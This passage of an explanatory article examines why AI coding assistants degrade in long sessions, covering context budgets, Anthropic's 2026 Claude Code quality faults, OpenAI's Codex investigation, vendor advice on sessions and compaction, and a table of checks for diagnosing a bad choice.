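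Telling a model about a limit doesn't always cause trouble. In the blogger's test, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded every time when told that it had about 500 tokens left. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) told a 30-billion-parameter coding model that it had 1,532 tokens for each repair but didn't enforce the limit. The model solved 76.5% of the tasks when told the limit and 73.5% when told nothing. It used about 9,300 tokens per task despite the stated limit, so it seems to have largely ignored it. Both tests used short tasks, and neither reproduces the situation of an agent that is deep into a job and appears to be running out of context.

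A harness could instead tell the model how much context space is left. *Context Language Models* (2026) found that models estimate the length of their own context less accurately as it grows, and that simple hints improve the estimates considerably. In LOCA-bench, however, messages about the remaining space helped Gemini 3 Flash but seemed to hurt DeepSeek-V3.2.

### The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

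In early 2026 many users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the company's own software. Models accessed directly through its programming interface (API) were unaffected.

| Change | Introduced | Corrected | Models affected | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
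| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly lower results in internal tests |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices (no figure) |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

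Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Users could raise the setting, but most kept the default. The lower setting made the assistant less capable in new sessions as well as old ones.

Deleting the reasoning did harm by changing the history that the model read. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the context so that the model can see on later turns why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour without activity, when the provider's cached copy of the text has expired. Claude Code was supposed to remove old reasoning once, when the session resumed, and then go back to keeping all of it.

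A bug deleted the old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the assistant was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The edits stayed in the history without the reasons for them. The repeated deletions also prevented cache reuse, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out sooner than expected.

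This fault shortened the context but caused the symptoms that users associate with a context that is too long. It also affected older sessions, which tend to be long, so users could easily have blamed the length. Starting a new session would have helped with either problem. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) mentions having 11 sessions open that had sat idle in this way, and estimates spending more time in such sessions than in recently started ones.

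The instruction to write less limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

The 3% figure applies to that instruction alone. Anthropic published no measurement of the damage from the deleted reasoning. The company's diagnosis is credible because the mechanism explains the symptoms and engineers found the fault in the code. Finding it took them more than a week, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug.

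### OpenAI's search for a single cause

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex six months earlier. Tibo (2025) reported on 31 October, in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, that the team had found no single large problem. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a fault in how the software picked tokens had made the model switch languages mid-answer.

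Compaction was a more likely cause. More sessions were using it than before, and OpenAI's evaluations showed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. The report gives no figures for the drop, and sessions with more compactions may also be longer or harder. But the number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady for several weeks, so longer conversations probably didn't cause the rise in complaints. OpenAI changed its software to avoid summarizing earlier summaries.

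The choice of harness may matter most when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two harnesses running Qwen3.6 on the same 169 coding tasks. The difference in results was largest with a window of 20,480 tokens and close to zero with 262,144. The researchers tested the window sizes at different times, so other changes may have contributed.

### What the makers advise

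Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (15 April 2026) describes the effect of a longer context as slight, but most of its advice is about keeping unneeded text out of the context. It recommends starting a new session for each new task. When an attempt fails, it recommends rewinding to the point just before the attempt and giving a better instruction, which removes the failed attempt from the context. For work that produces a lot of text, such as searching a codebase, it suggests using a subagent, a separate copy of the model that returns only its conclusion.

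Anthropic also recommends compacting before the window is nearly full and stating what the summary should keep. It warns that the model is "at its least intelligent point when compacting", because the history is then at its longest. Garrit avoids automatic summaries for the same reason and starts new sessions from a specification written by hand.

Anthropic's documentation is stricter about repeated corrections. After two failed corrections of the same problem, it recommends clearing the session and writing a new prompt that includes what the user has learned. It also recommends having a subagent review finished work from a fresh context, and setting up a test that must pass before the assistant can stop. (Claude Code lets it stop anyway after the test has blocked it eight times in a row.)

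OpenAI's advice about long conversations depends on the kind of work. Since the investigation, Codex has warned users that long conversations and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends small steps and goals that Codex can check. But *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a 2026 OpenAI white paper, encourages users to keep one long conversation for each important area of work, such as following up on messages or maintaining a project. It suggests storing decisions in files that the user can read and correct, because the message history isn't always enough. The paper draws mainly on one person's working habits and doesn't compare long conversations with shorter ones.

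The makers of coding assistants can see far more sessions than any user, but these guides contain no success rates. Anthropic writes that a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections. The two sessions differ in both history and prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

### Checks for a single session

A user or researcher can also use a saved situation to find out why an assistant made a bad choice, by repeating the decision with different contexts. Each context, including the old one, should end with the same short brief stating the task, the current state of the code and what earlier attempts have ruled out. Otherwise a new session might do better just because it has better instructions.

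| Comparison | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Old history, sampled several times | Most choices are good | An unlucky draw |
| Old history and a new session | The new session does better | Something in the old history |
| New session with and without irrelevant text | The added text makes it worse | Length |
| Old history with failed attempts kept, or replaced by neutral text of equal length | The replacement does better | Earlier errors |
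| Old history with and without the deleted reasoning or decisions | Restoring them helps | Lost history |
| Same text and settings sent through the harness and directly to the model | The direct request does better | A fault in the harness |
| Same history with a small or a large stated window | The large one does better | A perceived limit |

More than one check may show a difference, because the causes can occur together. If the model does just as badly in the new session, the cause may be the code, the brief or the model itself.

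Each version of the context needs several runs. Suppose the old history leads to a good repair in three of ten runs and a new session in eight of ten. If the two contexts were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time. Adding text can also change the result regardless of its content. In the experiments by Nabi and colleagues, one uninformative sentence raised success by 7.2 percentage points under an enforced budget. Restoring a lost decision should therefore be compared with adding an unrelated passage of the same length.

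Restoring the project is safer from a full copy of its folder, because Claude Code can rewind files that it changed with its editing tools but not changes made by commands it ran. The model's exact input can be harder to recover. The service described in *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps a complete log of each session and can go back to the events just before a given action, but the harness may alter those events before the model reads them. Anthropic also notes that in an earlier design, a harness bug, a lost network message and a crashed container all looked the same from outside. Checking for harness faults therefore requires a record of the text that the model received.
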